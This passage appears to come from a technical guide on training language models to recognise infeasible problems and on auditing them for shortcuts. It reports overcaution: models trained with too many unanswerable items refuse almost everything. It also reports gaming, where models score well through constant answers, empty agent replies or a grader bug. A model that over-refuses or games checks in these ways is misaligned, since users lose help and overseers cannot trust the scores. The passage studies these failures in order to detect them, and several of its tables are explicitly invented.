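However, the rule assumes that training simply raises the average reward. Peng and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the model never solves a feasible problem, each response earns either 0 or ρ. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of ρ, so penalties of 0.5 and 2 produce the same update. The update away from "unsolvable" on this problem is just as strong as the update towards it on an infeasible problem, where responses earn 0 or 1.

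So if a model says "unsolvable" equally often on both kinds of problem and solves none of the feasible ones, the more common label determines which way GRPO pushes it. For problems beyond the model's ability, an even ratio is then the neutral choice, whatever the penalty. Without any penalty, the unsolved feasible problems produce no update at all, and only the infeasible ones push. (This again leaves out the reward for admitting incapacity.)

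### Studies that varied the share

Other studies have varied the share of unanswerable training problems, although most include questions that lack information as well as contradictory ones. Shi and colleagues tried 1%, 30% and 50%, in addition to the 10% described in the first section. For Qwen2.5-7B, 1% made little difference. The model refused about 80% of unanswerable test problems when trained with 10%, and about 95% when trained with 30% or 50%. Its accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% with no unanswerable training data to 45% when half the data was unanswerable. The small mathematics model that barely changed when trained with 10% refused about 90% of unanswerable test problems when trained with 30%.

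Shi and colleagues did not penalise false refusals, so at the even split a model that couldn't tell answerable from unanswerable problems would have done best by refusing everything. Qwen2.5-7B did not do this, so it must have told many of them apart, either by the missing information or by some trace of the rewriting. It is also unclear how much of the lost accuracy comes from false refusals, because replacing half the data halves the number of answerable problems, which alone could lower accuracy. Adding unanswerable problems to a fixed set of answerable ones would separate the two effects.

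The same ratio can have opposite effects on models of different strength. *To Answer or to Abstain* trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. One version started directly with reinforcement learning, while the other first learned from 5,000 worked examples by a stronger model. The table gives refusals and correct answers on the test questions, in percent.

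| Unanswerable share in training | Direct: refused | Direct: correct | After examples: refused | After examples: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 47.2 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| 10% | 6.0 | 48.3 | 0.1 | 54.5 |
| 20% | 29.3 | 42.5 | 0.4 | 55.1 |
| 30% | 52.2 | 30.5 | 1.8 | 55.7 |

By the rule above, when 30% of the questions are unanswerable, a model that can't tell which ones they are should attempt every question only if it answers more than 43% of the answerable ones correctly. A model trained only on the worked examples already answered 53% of the test questions correctly. The other model presumably started well below the threshold, so refusing earned it a higher reward early in training, and a model that refuses gets little practice at searching.

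*To Answer or to Abstain* also tested a fixed reward for refusing any question. Without the worked examples, a reward of just 0.05 led the model to refuse 99.9% of the time. This is partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so on a question where no response is correct, a reward of 0.05 for refusing pushes the model toward refusing as strongly as a reward of 1 would.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) used about equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in its data, to avoid biasing the model before reinforcement learning. But the other studies' results don't point to one best ratio. This may be because, under the decision rule, the share of infeasible problems above which always refusing is the better strategy depends on how often the model can solve the feasible ones. That rate differs between models and changes during training.

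### What a constant answer scores

Peng and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model recognised 95.2% of the infeasible easy mazes but solved 0.0% of the feasible ones, much as before training. A model that called every maze unsolvable would score 100% and 0%. The results of training on feasible data alone make it more plausible that the model was giving nearly the same answer every time. After that training, it recognised 93.6% of the infeasible easy mazes without the penalty and 0.0% with it, but solved at most 0.5% of the feasible ones either way. It seems to have switched from giving one answer almost every time to giving another, without learning to solve mazes. This isn't certain, because a model can also detect a blocked route without being able to write out an open one.

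Peng and colleagues summarise each model by the mean of its solving and recognition rates. A model that calls every problem unsolvable would score 50. The smaller model's mean rose from 32.4 to 50.9, only slightly above that score. The larger model's mean of 78.6 is well above it.

Benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, have the same problem. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, where an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. They report that 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader passes an agent on these tasks if the database stays unchanged, so an agent that returns only empty responses scores 38%, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o. On the shop tasks, the same empty responses score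 only 6%.

An agent that does nothing also passes 4.4% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, because the grader accepts an empty reply to questions that have no answer. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask benchmark developers to report the results of trivial agents. At least seven of the ten benchmarks they assessed lacked these results. If the grader required an explicit statement that the task is impossible, an empty reply would no longer pass, but an agent that always made that statement would still get the 38%.

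This can happen even when the grader requires such a statement. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made tasks infeasible by removing tools that every successful run had used, and asked agents to reply with a stop signal. The τ-bench portion has 165 original tasks and 107 infeasible ones, so an agent that always stopped would be right on 107 of 272 (39.3%). The best of the nine models on this measure, GPT-5.5, was right on 101 (37.1%), completing 32 of the original tasks and stopping on 69 of the infeasible ones.

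Pooling all four of their datasets hides this. On the pooled tasks, always stopping scores about 31%, while GPT-5.5 scores about 72%. Most of GPT-5.5's errors on τ-bench were feasible tasks that it failed to complete, so its low score there doesn't mean that it judged feasibility worse than a constant answer would.

Paired scores such as ADR avoid this difficulty, because a model that always gives the same answer gets no pair right. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of agent tasks, each with one task the agent should carry out and one it should decline. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right.

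A paired score doesn't show whether a model is weaker on feasible or infeasible tasks, so the accuracy on each is also needed. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports all three measures for 60 pairs of agent tasks, before and after improving the software around a model, such as its prompts and control logic, but not the model itself. Correct abstention rose from 61.7% to 83.3%, completion of feasible tasks from 68.3% to 76.7%, and paired success from 48.3% to 70.0%. If the model had only become more likely to refuse, correct abstention would have risen but completion of feasible tasks would have fallen.

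### A working procedure

The following procedure keeps the ratio from becoming a shortcut and exposes a model that has settled on a constant answer:

1. Use equal numbers of feasible and infeasible instances within every family, size and difficulty bin. If a lower infeasible share works better, lower it by the same proportion in every bin. Adding a family that contains only feasible instances would lower the overall share too, but it would make that family a cue.
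2. Before training, let the model attempt feasible instances from each bin to estimate ε. Where ε − ρ is below the ratio of infeasible to feasible instances, a constant "infeasible" pays. The developer can then start with easier instances, train on worked examples first or reduce the infeasible share. A larger penalty may help, but GRPO can cancel much of the increase.
3. Calculate what "always infeasible" and "always attempt" would score in each bin, using the same grader as for the model.
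4. For each bin, report the share of feasible instances solved, the share of infeasible instances recognised and the share of feasible instances wrongly called infeasible. With twins, add the paired score.
5. When choosing between versions of the trained model, reject any that gains on one label by losing on the other. Luo and colleagues adopt a new version only if neither abstention nor paired success falls on a fixed validation set and at least one of them rises.

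With GRPO, the developer should also track the ratio during training, because a problem produces no update when all responses to it earn the same reward. Once a model recognises nearly every infeasible graph, for example, those graphs stop contributing, and the problems that still produce updates may be mostly feasible.

### When real tasks are rarely infeasible

An even ratio suits training and testing, but most tasks that people give a model probably do have a solution. Suppose a model recognises a share r of infeasible instances and wrongly calls a share f of feasible ones infeasible. If a share π of real tasks is infeasible, the share of its "infeasible" verdicts that are correct is

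πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

For a model with r = 90% and f = 5%, this gives:

| Infeasible share of tasks | "Infeasible" verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 1% | 15% |

If 2% of real instances are infeasible, nearly three quarters of this model's "infeasible" verdicts would be false, even though it performs very well on a balanced test. The share of correct verdicts also depends strongly on f, so the test set needs many feasible instances to estimate it precisely. If the 5% estimate of f comes from 400 feasible instances, its standard error is 1.1 points. Varying f by two standard errors in each direction gives a share of correct "infeasible" verdicts between about 20% and 40%.

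If the model gives a probability that a task is infeasible, the developer can correct it by converting it to odds, multiplying by the real ratio of infeasible to feasible tasks, and dividing by the ratio in training. After balanced training, a probability of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If 2% of real tasks are infeasible, the corrected odds are 9 × 2/98 ≈ 0.18, or a probability of about 16%. The model's original probability would have to be above 98% for the corrected probability to be above 50%. This correction assumes that real feasible and infeasible tasks resemble the training instances with the same label, and that the model's probabilities are accurate at the training ratio.

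The developer can also account for the real frequency of infeasible problems by giving each training problem a weight equal to its label's real share divided by its share of the training data. If 2% of real problems are infeasible and the training data is balanced, infeasible problems get a weight of 0.04 and feasible ones 1.96. With GRPO, the weights have to multiply the updates rather than the rewards, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would cancel the weights. The model may hardly learn from infeasible problems with such a small weight, so it seems better to train on balanced data first and apply the weights only near the end.

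The correction is unnecessary where the model can supply a refutation that a program checks. No feasible instance has a valid refutation, so f is zero for verdicts that pass the check, and those verdicts are correct at any ratio.

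## Testing a trained model by changing the cues

To find out whether a trained model relies on a cue, a developer can change the cue without changing the label and see whether the model's output changes. The developer also needs a control edit that changes the instance about as much but leaves the cue alone, because some models' outputs also change after irrelevant edits.

### Adding and removing a cue

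The generator described earlier writes exactly four clauses per variable and makes a formula infeasible by adding one more clause. With 100 variables, its feasible formulas have 400 clauses and its infeasible ones have 401, so a model trained on them may have learned to tell them apart by clause count.

To put this cue into a feasible formula, the developer adds a redundant clause, which already follows from the others. For example, "x or y or z" and "not x or y or w" imply "y or z or w". A random formula of this size contains about 70 pairs of clauses that yield such a third clause. Adding one brings the formula to 401 clauses without changing its solutions. For the control, the developer adds the same clause and deletes another, which brings the count back to 400. The formula is still feasible, because deleting a clause can't make a feasible formula infeasible.

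To remove the cue from an infeasible formula, the developer deletes a clause that the contradiction doesn't need and confirms with a solver that the rest is still infeasible. The control also adds a redundant clause, which restores the count of 401. Here are invented results for 400 formulas with each label:

| Label | Edit | Clauses | "Infeasible" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Add a redundant clause | 400 → 401 | 5% → 30% |
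| Feasible | Control: add it and delete another | 400 → 400 | 5% → 7% |
| Infeasible | Delete an unneeded clause | 401 → 400 | 90% → 61% |
| Infeasible | Control: delete it and add a redundant one | 401 → 401 | 90% → 89% |

The added clause raises false verdicts by 25 percentage points and the control raises them by 2, so the clause count accounts for about 23 points. Removing the cue has a similar effect in the other direction. This model relies partly on the cue, since a model that relied only on the count would have gone from 0% to 100%. If the control had changed the verdicts as much as the cue did, the model would only be sensitive to edits. If neither had changed them, the model could still be using another cue, so each cue the audit finds needs its own test.

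Comparing each formula with its own edited version makes the test precise. If 104 of the 400 verdicts change to "infeasible" and 4 change the other way, the standard error of the 25-point rise is about 2.3 points. Some verdicts would change even between two runs on the same formula, because language models usually sample their answers at random. Running the model twice on the unedited formulas shows how many.

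In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) illustrate why the control matters. They tested whether negation words mislead models in natural language inference by adding statements that are always true, such as "and green is not red", to the hypotheses. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. But it also fell to 67.4% when they added phrases without a negation, such as "and red is red", repeated five times. Much of the first drop may therefore come from the odd extra text. The two edits also differed in length and position, so the remaining 13-point difference doesn't cleanly measure the effect of negation.

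The closest published test for infeasible problems is the comparison described earlier, in which Verma tested models on pigeonhole lookalikes and random feasible formulas. Verma decided in advance to conclude that models recognise the pigeonhole pattern only if the gap was at least 25 points in two models, but it was 17 points for Llama 3.3 and 2 for Llama 4. The lookalikes may also be harder than the random formulas, a problem that doesn't arise when both versions come from the same formula.

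### Which of two features a model learns

If a cue appears in every infeasible training instance and in no feasible one, the model could fit the labels by detecting either the cue or infeasibility. The same ambiguity arises in text classification. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters was fine-tuned to separate Spanish code from English prose. When it was then given Spanish prose and English code, it classified them by language.

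A single "strength" score for each feature predicted which of two competing features the fine-tuned model would follow in 92.4% of 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, including pairs left out when the scores were fitted. Language and unusual spelling were among the strongest features, while whether a passage contained a lie or harmful advice was among the weakest.

Feasibility is harder to detect than a lie in a short passage, so a model would probably rely on a conspicuous cue instead. However, these classifiers answered immediately, and a model that reasons at length before answering may behave differently. Stating the intended feature in the prompt usually made the fine-tuned model rely on it more, and prompts for infeasible problems normally state the task. For some pairs of features, the one the model relied on also depended on which values occurred together in training, so a strength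 score is only a guide to which cues to test first.

### Changing the form but not the meaning

A developer who has no particular cue in mind can reorder the clauses, rename the variables or add irrelevant clauses (filler) and see whether accuracy changes. Verma proves that reordering and renaming preserve both the label and the length of the shortest refutation, so any change in accuracy must come from the presentation. Filler also preserves the label if it has a solution and uses only new variables, but it makes the input longer.

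Versions of the same formula aren't independent tests. Llama 3.3's drop in accuracy on shuffled pigeonhole formulas, described earlier, was measured on 15 versions of each of five formulas. The drop was at least 86 points for every formula, but with only five formulas, a two-sided sign test can't give a p-value below 0.0625.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* applied many such changes to formulas with two literals per clause. The clause "x or y" means that if x is false, y must be true, so each clause gives implications between literals. The formula is infeasible exactly when these implications lead from some variable to its negation and back. A program can check this quickly without trial and error, so the paper treats failures on these formulas as a gap in reasoning rather than in search.

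| Family | Label | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Implication cycle | Infeasible | Implications lead from a literal to its negation and back |
| Equivalences | Feasible | Every other variable copies or negates one of a few free variables |
| Backbone | Feasible | Some variables have forced values, and the others all appear with the same sign |
| Bridge | Feasible | One clause joins a part without negations to a part with only negations |
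| Duplicate | Same as the original | Two copies of a formula with different variable names |

The main experiment tested seven openly available models on the first four families, with ten formulas per setting and six wordings of each. As implication cycles grew from 5 to 100 clauses, Qwen3-Next-80B's accuracy fell from 100% to 76.7% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 91.7% to 40.0%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus fell from 95.0% to zero, mainly because it often gave no usable verdict. Across all sizes, it was right on 32% of these formulas, called 20% feasible, and gave no usable verdict on nearly half. Many of its responses hit the token limit.

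Most of these experiments fixed only the number of clauses, although the abstract reports sharp changes "even when surface statistics are held fixed". In the backbone family, accuracy dropped by about 10% on average as the forced share rose from none to all. Changing the ratio of free to bound variables in the equivalences, or the density of variables in the bridge family, had larger effects, but both changes also alter the number of variables.

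Two experiments came closer to holding the surface statistics constant. Moving the bridge clause to another place in the list had no significant effect. Moving the point where an implication cycle turns back had a significant effect at 75 clauses (p = 0.007), but only in a test that included the extreme positions. At an extreme position, the construction produces a clause that repeats a single literal, which immediately determines that variable's value. There was no consistent effect across sizes (p = 0.81). The evidence for sharp changes when the surface is truly unchanged is therefore weak.

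The changes of form had clearer effects:

- Shuffling the clauses significantly affected accuracy in all four families, though it helped with the equivalences.
- Filler lowered accuracy in the three feasible families but had no clear effect on implication cycles.
- Copying 50 clauses with new variable names made a problem about as hard as one with 100 different clauses, so the models apparently made little use of the repetition.
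- The six fixed wordings gave similar results, but accuracy was about 25 points lower when a language model rewrote the clauses as stories.

Some of the drop on stories could come from wrong labels, even though a language model checked each rewritten clause. If 1% of clauses were still wrong, about 40% of formulas with 50 clauses would contain an error. An implication cycle is infeasible only if all its core clauses are intact, so an error in one of them could make the formula feasible.

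None of these models had trained on the benchmark's formulas, so the drops show that the models are sensitive to a formula's form, but not that they learned a shortcut from this generator. When a model has trained on a generator's output, the kind of errors it makes can help reveal a shortcut. For example, if the generator always put the contradiction first and the model learned to look there, shuffling should make it miss more infeasible formulas but have little effect on its answers for feasible ones.

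### Comparing accuracy with hardness

Another test checks whether a model does worse where the problems are harder. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested five models on random three-literal formulas with at most ten variables and densities from 1 to 11. They presented each formula as a menu problem, in which every clause became a person with likes and dislikes, and the model had to find a suitable order or report that none existed. Accuracy was high at low and high densities but fell to about 10% near the threshold, except for DeepSeek R1, which also did worse there but still beat the other models' accuracy in the easy regions.

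Hazra and colleagues infer that the models other than R1 rely on statistical patterns, which help far from the threshold but are mostly absent near it. For example, a model may associate long prompts with infeasibility, and the infeasible formulas in their data tended to have more clauses. Some models called a formula unsatisfiable simply because it looked too complex.

Limited search ability would produce the same curve. With ten variables, on average 26% of assignments satisfy a formula at density 1, so a few guesses will usually find one. At density 4.2, on average fewer than 4 of the 1,024 assignments do. At much higher densities, contradictions appear after a few steps. A model that searches correctly but stops early would therefore do worst near the threshold.

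Several findings favour this explanation, at least for part of the drop:

- The models other than R1 did better on formulas with more solutions, even within the hard region.
- R1's written reasoning showed systematic search with backtracking, but it sometimes stopped before covering all the possibilities, overlooked a clause or lost track of a value.
- R1 was nearly perfect on two-literal formulas, which need little search. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast for GPT-5, which stayed strong on two-literal formulas with 50 variables but did much worse on three-literal ones of that size.
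- Most models' bias towards "feasible" in Zhang and colleagues' study, even at high densities, is the opposite of what a link between long prompts and infeasibility would produce.

A developer can separate the two explanations by testing formulas whose density is a misleading sign of their difficulty. A formula with 10 variables and 60 clauses is very dense, but it is easy to solve if every clause contains at least one literal without a negation, because setting every variable to true satisfies it. A model that calls many such formulas infeasible is probably reacting to their density or length. Conversely, a sparse formula can contain the eight-clause core from the first section. If the model's errors depend on density, it is using a shortcut, but if they depend on the amount of search required, limited ability is the better explanation.

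### Asking for evidence

A correct verdict can be a lucky guess, so the developer can require evidence that a program can check. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* required a solution whenever a model judged a formula feasible. The table shows some of the largest gaps, and one smaller one, in percent.

| Family and number of clauses | Model | Correct verdict | Valid solution |
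|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalences, 20 | Llama-3.3-70B | 96.7 | 0.0 |
| Equivalences, 50 | GPT-OSS-120B | 100.0 | 8.3 |
| Bridge, 200 | Qwen3-Next-80B | 93.3 | 16.7 |
| Backbone, 100 | GPT-OSS-120B | 100.0 | 83.3 |

The simplest evidence that a formula is infeasible is an unsatisfiable core. The model lists the clause numbers, and a solver confirms that those clauses have no solution. A model could always pass this check by listing every clause, so the grader should also require that deleting any one listed clause leaves the others feasible.

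A refutation gives more detail. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) describes the common DRAT format. A solver lists the clauses it deduces, ending with the empty clause, and a separate program checks every deduction. In the simplest check, the program assumes all the new clause's literals are false, fills in the values this forces and looks for a contradiction. The six-clause example in the first section needs only two lines. The first is "not v", where v is the first variable, because making v true leads to a contradiction. The second is the empty clause, because making v false does too.

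The grader must also check that the refutation starts from the right problem, since a model could misquote a clause and refute a different formula. The checker in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) works backwards from the empty clause to find the steps used to derive it. It certifies the verdict only if all of these steps pass and every assumption they rely on appears in the original problem.

Graders can have bugs too. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) describes a grader that searched a checker's output for the word "VERIFIED", which also occurs in "NOT VERIFIED". Submitting a bogus refutation of a feasible formula exposed the bug, because the checker rejected the refutation but the grader accepted it. This is a sound control because no feasible formula has a valid refutation. Corrupting one line of a valid refutation is less reliable, because the checker can sometimes complete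 the proof anyway.

A valid refutation proves that the verdict is correct, but doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have predicted the verdict from the clause count and then found a refutation. Written explanations are even weaker evidence. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, Gemini-Pro justified a wrong answer by calling two different sentences "syntactically identical".

For some uses, it doesn't matter whether the model guesses that a formula is infeasible before finding a contradiction, because its verdict counts only if it then finds a real one. But a cue could make it stop looking for solutions too early. The developer can test for this by repeating the cue experiment with refutations required and counting every attempted refutation of a feasible formula, including those that fail the check. If adding the cue makes these attempts more common, the model is still using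 it.

In small puzzles, a complete search can serve as evidence that no solution exists. In *TSLM*, Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on search trees that included both dead ends and solutions. For each position, the model proposes several next moves and marks each as promising, failed or solved. A program then has the model expand the promising ones. When no promising moves remain, the search ends without a solution.

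Kim and colleagues' model solved all the feasible Game of 24 problems in their test and correctly ended without a solution on 97 of 100 infeasible ones. It had not trained on any infeasible problems, so it could not have learned from this training which cues mark a problem as infeasible. Three other versions, one trained on solutions alone, one on whole searches written as a single text and one with reinforcement learning, did not identify any infeasible problems. The version trained on whole searches gave no answer on three of them, but only because its output ran too long.

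Even so, the 97 searches don't prove that those problems are infeasible. Four numbers allow up to 36 first moves (six pairs, each with a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), but the model selected at most five moves to consider at each position. A program could accept such a search as evidence only after checking that it covers every possible move at every position.

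## Checking transfer to generators the model has not seen

Changing a cue by hand tests only the cues a developer has thought of. Testing the model on instances from a generator it never trained on changes all the training generator's cues at once, including ones nobody has noticed. If the model stays accurate, it probably doesn't depend on those cues. But the test is informative only if little else changes along with the generator, and published transfer tests often change much more.

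### Four kinds of held-out test

| Test instances | Cues | Work needed for a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Same generator, new random seeds | The same | The same |
| Same generator, larger sizes | Mostly the same | The same method, but more of it |
| Different construction of the same problem | Different | About the same, if size and hardness match |
| Different problem | Different | Different |

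A random seed is the number that determines a generator's random choices. Instances generated with new seeds have the same feature distributions as the training instances, so a shortcut works equally well on them. This apparently happened with the second network that Selsam and colleagues trained. Testing with new seeds can detect memorisation of individual instances, but not reliance on surface cues.

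Larger instances mainly test how far the model can search. Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on formulas with at most 40 variables, then ran it on feasible ones with 200. It solved under 10% of them with the 26 rounds of messages used in training, and 25% with four times as many rounds. A shortcut can still work on larger formulas, because an eight-clause core is as easy to detect among 4,000 clauses as among 400, and the sign imbalance of naively planted solutions becomes easier to detect as formulas grow. A model that relies on cues could therefore do better on large instances than one that reasons.

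Only a different construction of the same problem changes the cues without changing the task. The BERT experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues and the query-containment experiment both tested on instances from a different construction, and accuracy fell in both.

Testing on a different problem also changes the cues, but it adds new rules and may require knowledge that the training problems didn't. A low score could therefore mean that the model relied on a cue or that it doesn't understand the new problem.

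### Leaving out one family at a time

With several generator families for one problem, a developer can use each in turn as the unseen one:

1. Collect at least three families whose infeasible instances arise in different ways. Give them the same text format, range of sizes and ratio of labels.
2. Leave out one family, train on the others and test on the omitted one.
3. Train a reference model on the omitted family, from the same starting point and with the same number of instances and training steps. Test it on the same instances.
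4. Repeat this for every family.
5. Report the balanced accuracy for each omitted family next to its reference, along with the mean and the spread.

Here are invented results for three families of logical formulas, in percent:

| Omitted family | Feasible correct | Infeasible correct | Balanced accuracy | Reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded eight-clause core | 88 | 90 | 89 | 99 | 10 |
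| SR twins | 80 | 56 | 68 | 72 | 4 |
| Random, labelled by a solver | 84 | 46 | 65 | 85 | 20 |
| Mean | 84 | 64 | 74 | 85 | 11 |

The model fails about equally on the last two families, but comparison with the references suggests different causes. Even a model trained on SR twins gets only 72% of them right, so most of the errors on that family come from the difficulty of the problems. On the solver-labelled formulas, training on the family itself would have added 20 points. The model calls more than half of the infeasible formulas in this family feasible, as we would expect if it had learned to look for marks that they lack.

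The reference can also be too high. A model trained on formulas with an embedded core can reach 99% by detecting the core, so that cue may account for the entire 10-point gap in the first row. The audit with simple classifiers helps detect this problem. If a classifier that only counts clauses on the same variables also reaches 99% on this family, the reference is a poor guide to how well a reasoning model should do.

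The standard deviation of the three balanced accuracies is 13 points. With so few families, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends more than 30 points in each direction, however many instances each test contains. The mean therefore gives almost no information about a fourth family, and the separate rows matter more. Results also vary by chance between training runs, so it takes several runs to confirm a gap of a few points.

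If a model always gives a verdict and its balanced accuracy is clearly below 50%, something must be misleading it, because guessing or repeating one verdict would give 50%. For example, it may have learned that infeasible formulas are denser, when in the omitted family they are sparser.

Training a separate reference model for each family doubles the number of training runs. A single reference trained on all the families needs fewer runs, but it gets less practice on each family. Peng and colleagues needed about a day for 120 training steps on eight GPUs. At that speed, their six training families would take about seven days with one shared reference and twelve with separate ones.

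Those six families are mostly different problems, but the generator for Hamiltonian graphs allows a stricter test. A developer could train a model on two of the generator's three kinds of flaw, such as dead ends and bottlenecks, and test it on the third. The developer could then test it on graphs that have none of the three flaws but that a solver has shown to have no Hamiltonian cycle.

Gal and colleagues carried out half of the procedure when they trained a network on 10,000 constructed formulas and tested it on solver-labelled ones, where it scored 64.0%. There is no score for a matching network trained on solver-labelled formulas, but other results give a rough idea of what it would be. The standard network they built on, called GIN, scored 60.5% without their additions. In tests by Li and colleagues, a GIN trained on 160,000 solver-labelled formulas scored 95.4% on formulas of the same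 kind, so such formulas are not too hard for this type of network. The 16-fold difference in training data could still explain part of the gap, and training a network on 10,000 solver-labelled formulas would show how much.

### Transfer between formula families

Li and colleagues ran a reversed version of this test in G4SATBench, training on one family and testing on each of the others. The benchmark has seven families:

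- SR twins
- Random formulas with three literals per clause
- Two kinds of random formula that imitate industrial ones
- Formulas that encode three graph problems (cliques, dominating sets and vertex covers)

Two graph networks, NeuroSAT and GGNN, were trained to predict satisfiability, using 80,000 pairs of feasible and infeasible formulas from each family. The networks usually did poorly on other families, and training on SR twins transferred best.

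Both networks scored at least 96% on every easy family when trained on it, so difficulty can't explain their poor transfer on the easy formulas. But they may have failed for reasons other than reliance on cues. The easy clique formulas average about 17 clauses per variable, compared with 4.5 for the random three-literal formulas, and a network that has never trained on such dense formulas may handle them badly even if it learned no shortcut. The transfer test also used only one training run per network, whereas the scores within families are averages over three runs.

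Transfer depended on what the networks were trained to output. Li and colleagues also trained NeuroSAT to output solutions, using a training signal that rewards satisfied clauses and needs no labels. On easy formulas, networks trained on the SR twins or the three other random families transferred well. Those trained on the graph problems transferred poorly, and Li and colleagues suspect that these networks relied on features of those particular graphs. On medium formulas, transfer was limited for every family, but solutions to these formulas are much harder to find in any case. Even when trained and tested on medium SR twins, the network solved only 37% of the feasible formulas.

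In their third task, the networks had to mark which variables of an infeasible formula belong to an unsatisfiable core. They transferred well between all families except one of the imitation-industrial ones, but they may have done so by marking every variable as part of the core. That would produce the same pattern, because most variables lie outside the core in that family and inside it in the others. On the easy clique formulas, all seven networks that Li and colleagues compared had the same accuracy, 99.93%, which also suggests that they were giving one constant answer, something balanced accuracy would have revealed.

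Transfer between constructions can succeed when the model writes out its reasoning. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) trained transformers to write out their reasoning on small satisfiability problems. They were nearly perfect at judging whether formulas from distributions they had not trained on were satisfiable. In one dataset, feasible and infeasible formulas differed by a single token, which left very few surface cues for a shortcut. Most of the written reasoning also followed a correct procedure. The test formulas had at most 15 variables and were in the same size range as the training formulas, so the results don't show whether transfer holds for longer searches.

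### The 8-Puzzle and Zebra Logic

For language models rewarded for saying "unsolvable", the closest published test is the one by Peng and colleagues mentioned in the first section. They used two puzzles absent from the training data, the 8-Puzzle and Zebra Logic. In Zebra Logic, the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house and what belongs to whom. The test included 87 feasible and 100 infeasible instances of the 8-Puzzle, and 100 of each for Zebra Logic.

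The result on the 8-Puzzle is hard to interpret because the puzzle's infeasibility follows from a rule unlike any in the training puzzles. Eight numbered tiles and one gap fill a three-by-three frame, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Whether this is possible depends on the number of inversions, which are pairs of tiles where the larger number comes first when the tiles are read row by row:

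1. Sliding a tile sideways doesn't change the order in which the tiles are read, so the number of inversions stays the same.
2. Sliding a tile up or down moves it past exactly two others in that order. This changes the number of inversions by two or leaves it unchanged.
3. The number of inversions therefore stays odd or stays even throughout the game.
4. The finished puzzle has no inversions, and zero is even, so a start with an odd number is infeasible. Every start with an even number can be solved.

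If the tiles of an 8-puzzle are in order except that 7 and 8 are swapped, there is one inversion and the puzzle is infeasible. Swapping any two tiles changes whether the number of inversions is odd or even, and so whether the puzzle is feasible. Half of all 362,880 starting positions are therefore infeasible. If a generator draws positions uniformly, a classifier that can't tell two of the tiles apart can only guess.

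A model that can apply the rule only needs to count. Without the rule, it would have to search all 181,440 positions reachable from the start before it could rule out a solution.

Peng and colleagues report how many infeasible instances the model recognised and how many feasible ones it solved, but not how many feasible ones it wrongly called unsolvable. Their results therefore give only a range for the balanced accuracy of its verdicts. The lower limit applies if the model gave the verdict "unsolvable" for every feasible instance it failed to solve, and the upper limit applies if it never did so. The table shows both limits for the four-billion-parameter model, in percent.

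| Test | Infeasible recognised | Feasible solved | Limits on balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-Puzzle, before training | 0.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 to 50.0 |
| 8-Puzzle, after training | 15.8 | 26.4 | 21.1 to 57.9 |
| Zebra Logic, before training | 69.0 | 2.0 | 35.5 to 84.5 |
| Zebra Logic, after training | 87.0 | 8.8 | 47.9 to 93.5 |
| Main test set, after training | 87.5 | 69.4 | 78.5 to 93.8 |

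On the 8-Puzzle, the trained model's verdicts were at best slightly better than chance. Not knowing the parity rule could be enough to explain this. On Zebra Logic, the model recognized unsolvable instances at almost the same rate as on the main test set. But it also failed to solve 91.2% of the feasible instances and might have called most of them unsolvable, so its verdicts could be anywhere from slightly worse than guessing to as good as on familiar puzzles. Peng and colleagues conclude that the training transferred the ability to verify solvability to new tasks, but these figures don't establish that.

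On Zebra Logic, the 1.7-billion-parameter model may only have become more likely to answer "unsolvable", since its recognition rate rose from 36.0% to 47.3% while its solving rate fell from 9.0% to 5.3%. On the 8-Puzzle, it recognised only 1.0% of the infeasible instances.

Some larger models recognised nearly all the infeasible 8-Puzzles but were not good at solving feasible ones. GPT-5.1, at a low reasoning setting, recognised 98.0% and solved 28.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro recognised 97.0% and solved 43.6%. These models may have checked parity, which takes far less work than finding a solution, but they could also have reached these figures by often calling puzzles unsolvable. Publishing how often they called feasible puzzles unsolvable would largely settle which explanation is right. Training a reference model on 8-Puzzles would show whether a model of four billion parameters can learn the parity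 rule.

### Injected and real bugs

Research on bug detection offers a better-controlled comparison between constructed and natural instances. Real bugs are scarce, so developers usually train bug detectors on correct code with automatically injected errors, much as a generator edits a feasible problem to make it infeasible.

In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained CuBERT, a small language model for code, to detect variable misuse, where code uses the wrong variable. The training data had equal numbers of correct functions and functions with an injected bug. The detector was almost perfect on new functions with injected bugs. When they replaced those bugs with real ones from GitHub, its precision (the share of its warnings that are right) fell by 7% and its recall (the share of bugs it finds) by 56%. They then added many more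 correct functions to imitate real code, and precision dropped to 3%, mainly because bugs were now rare rather than because real bugs differ from injected ones.

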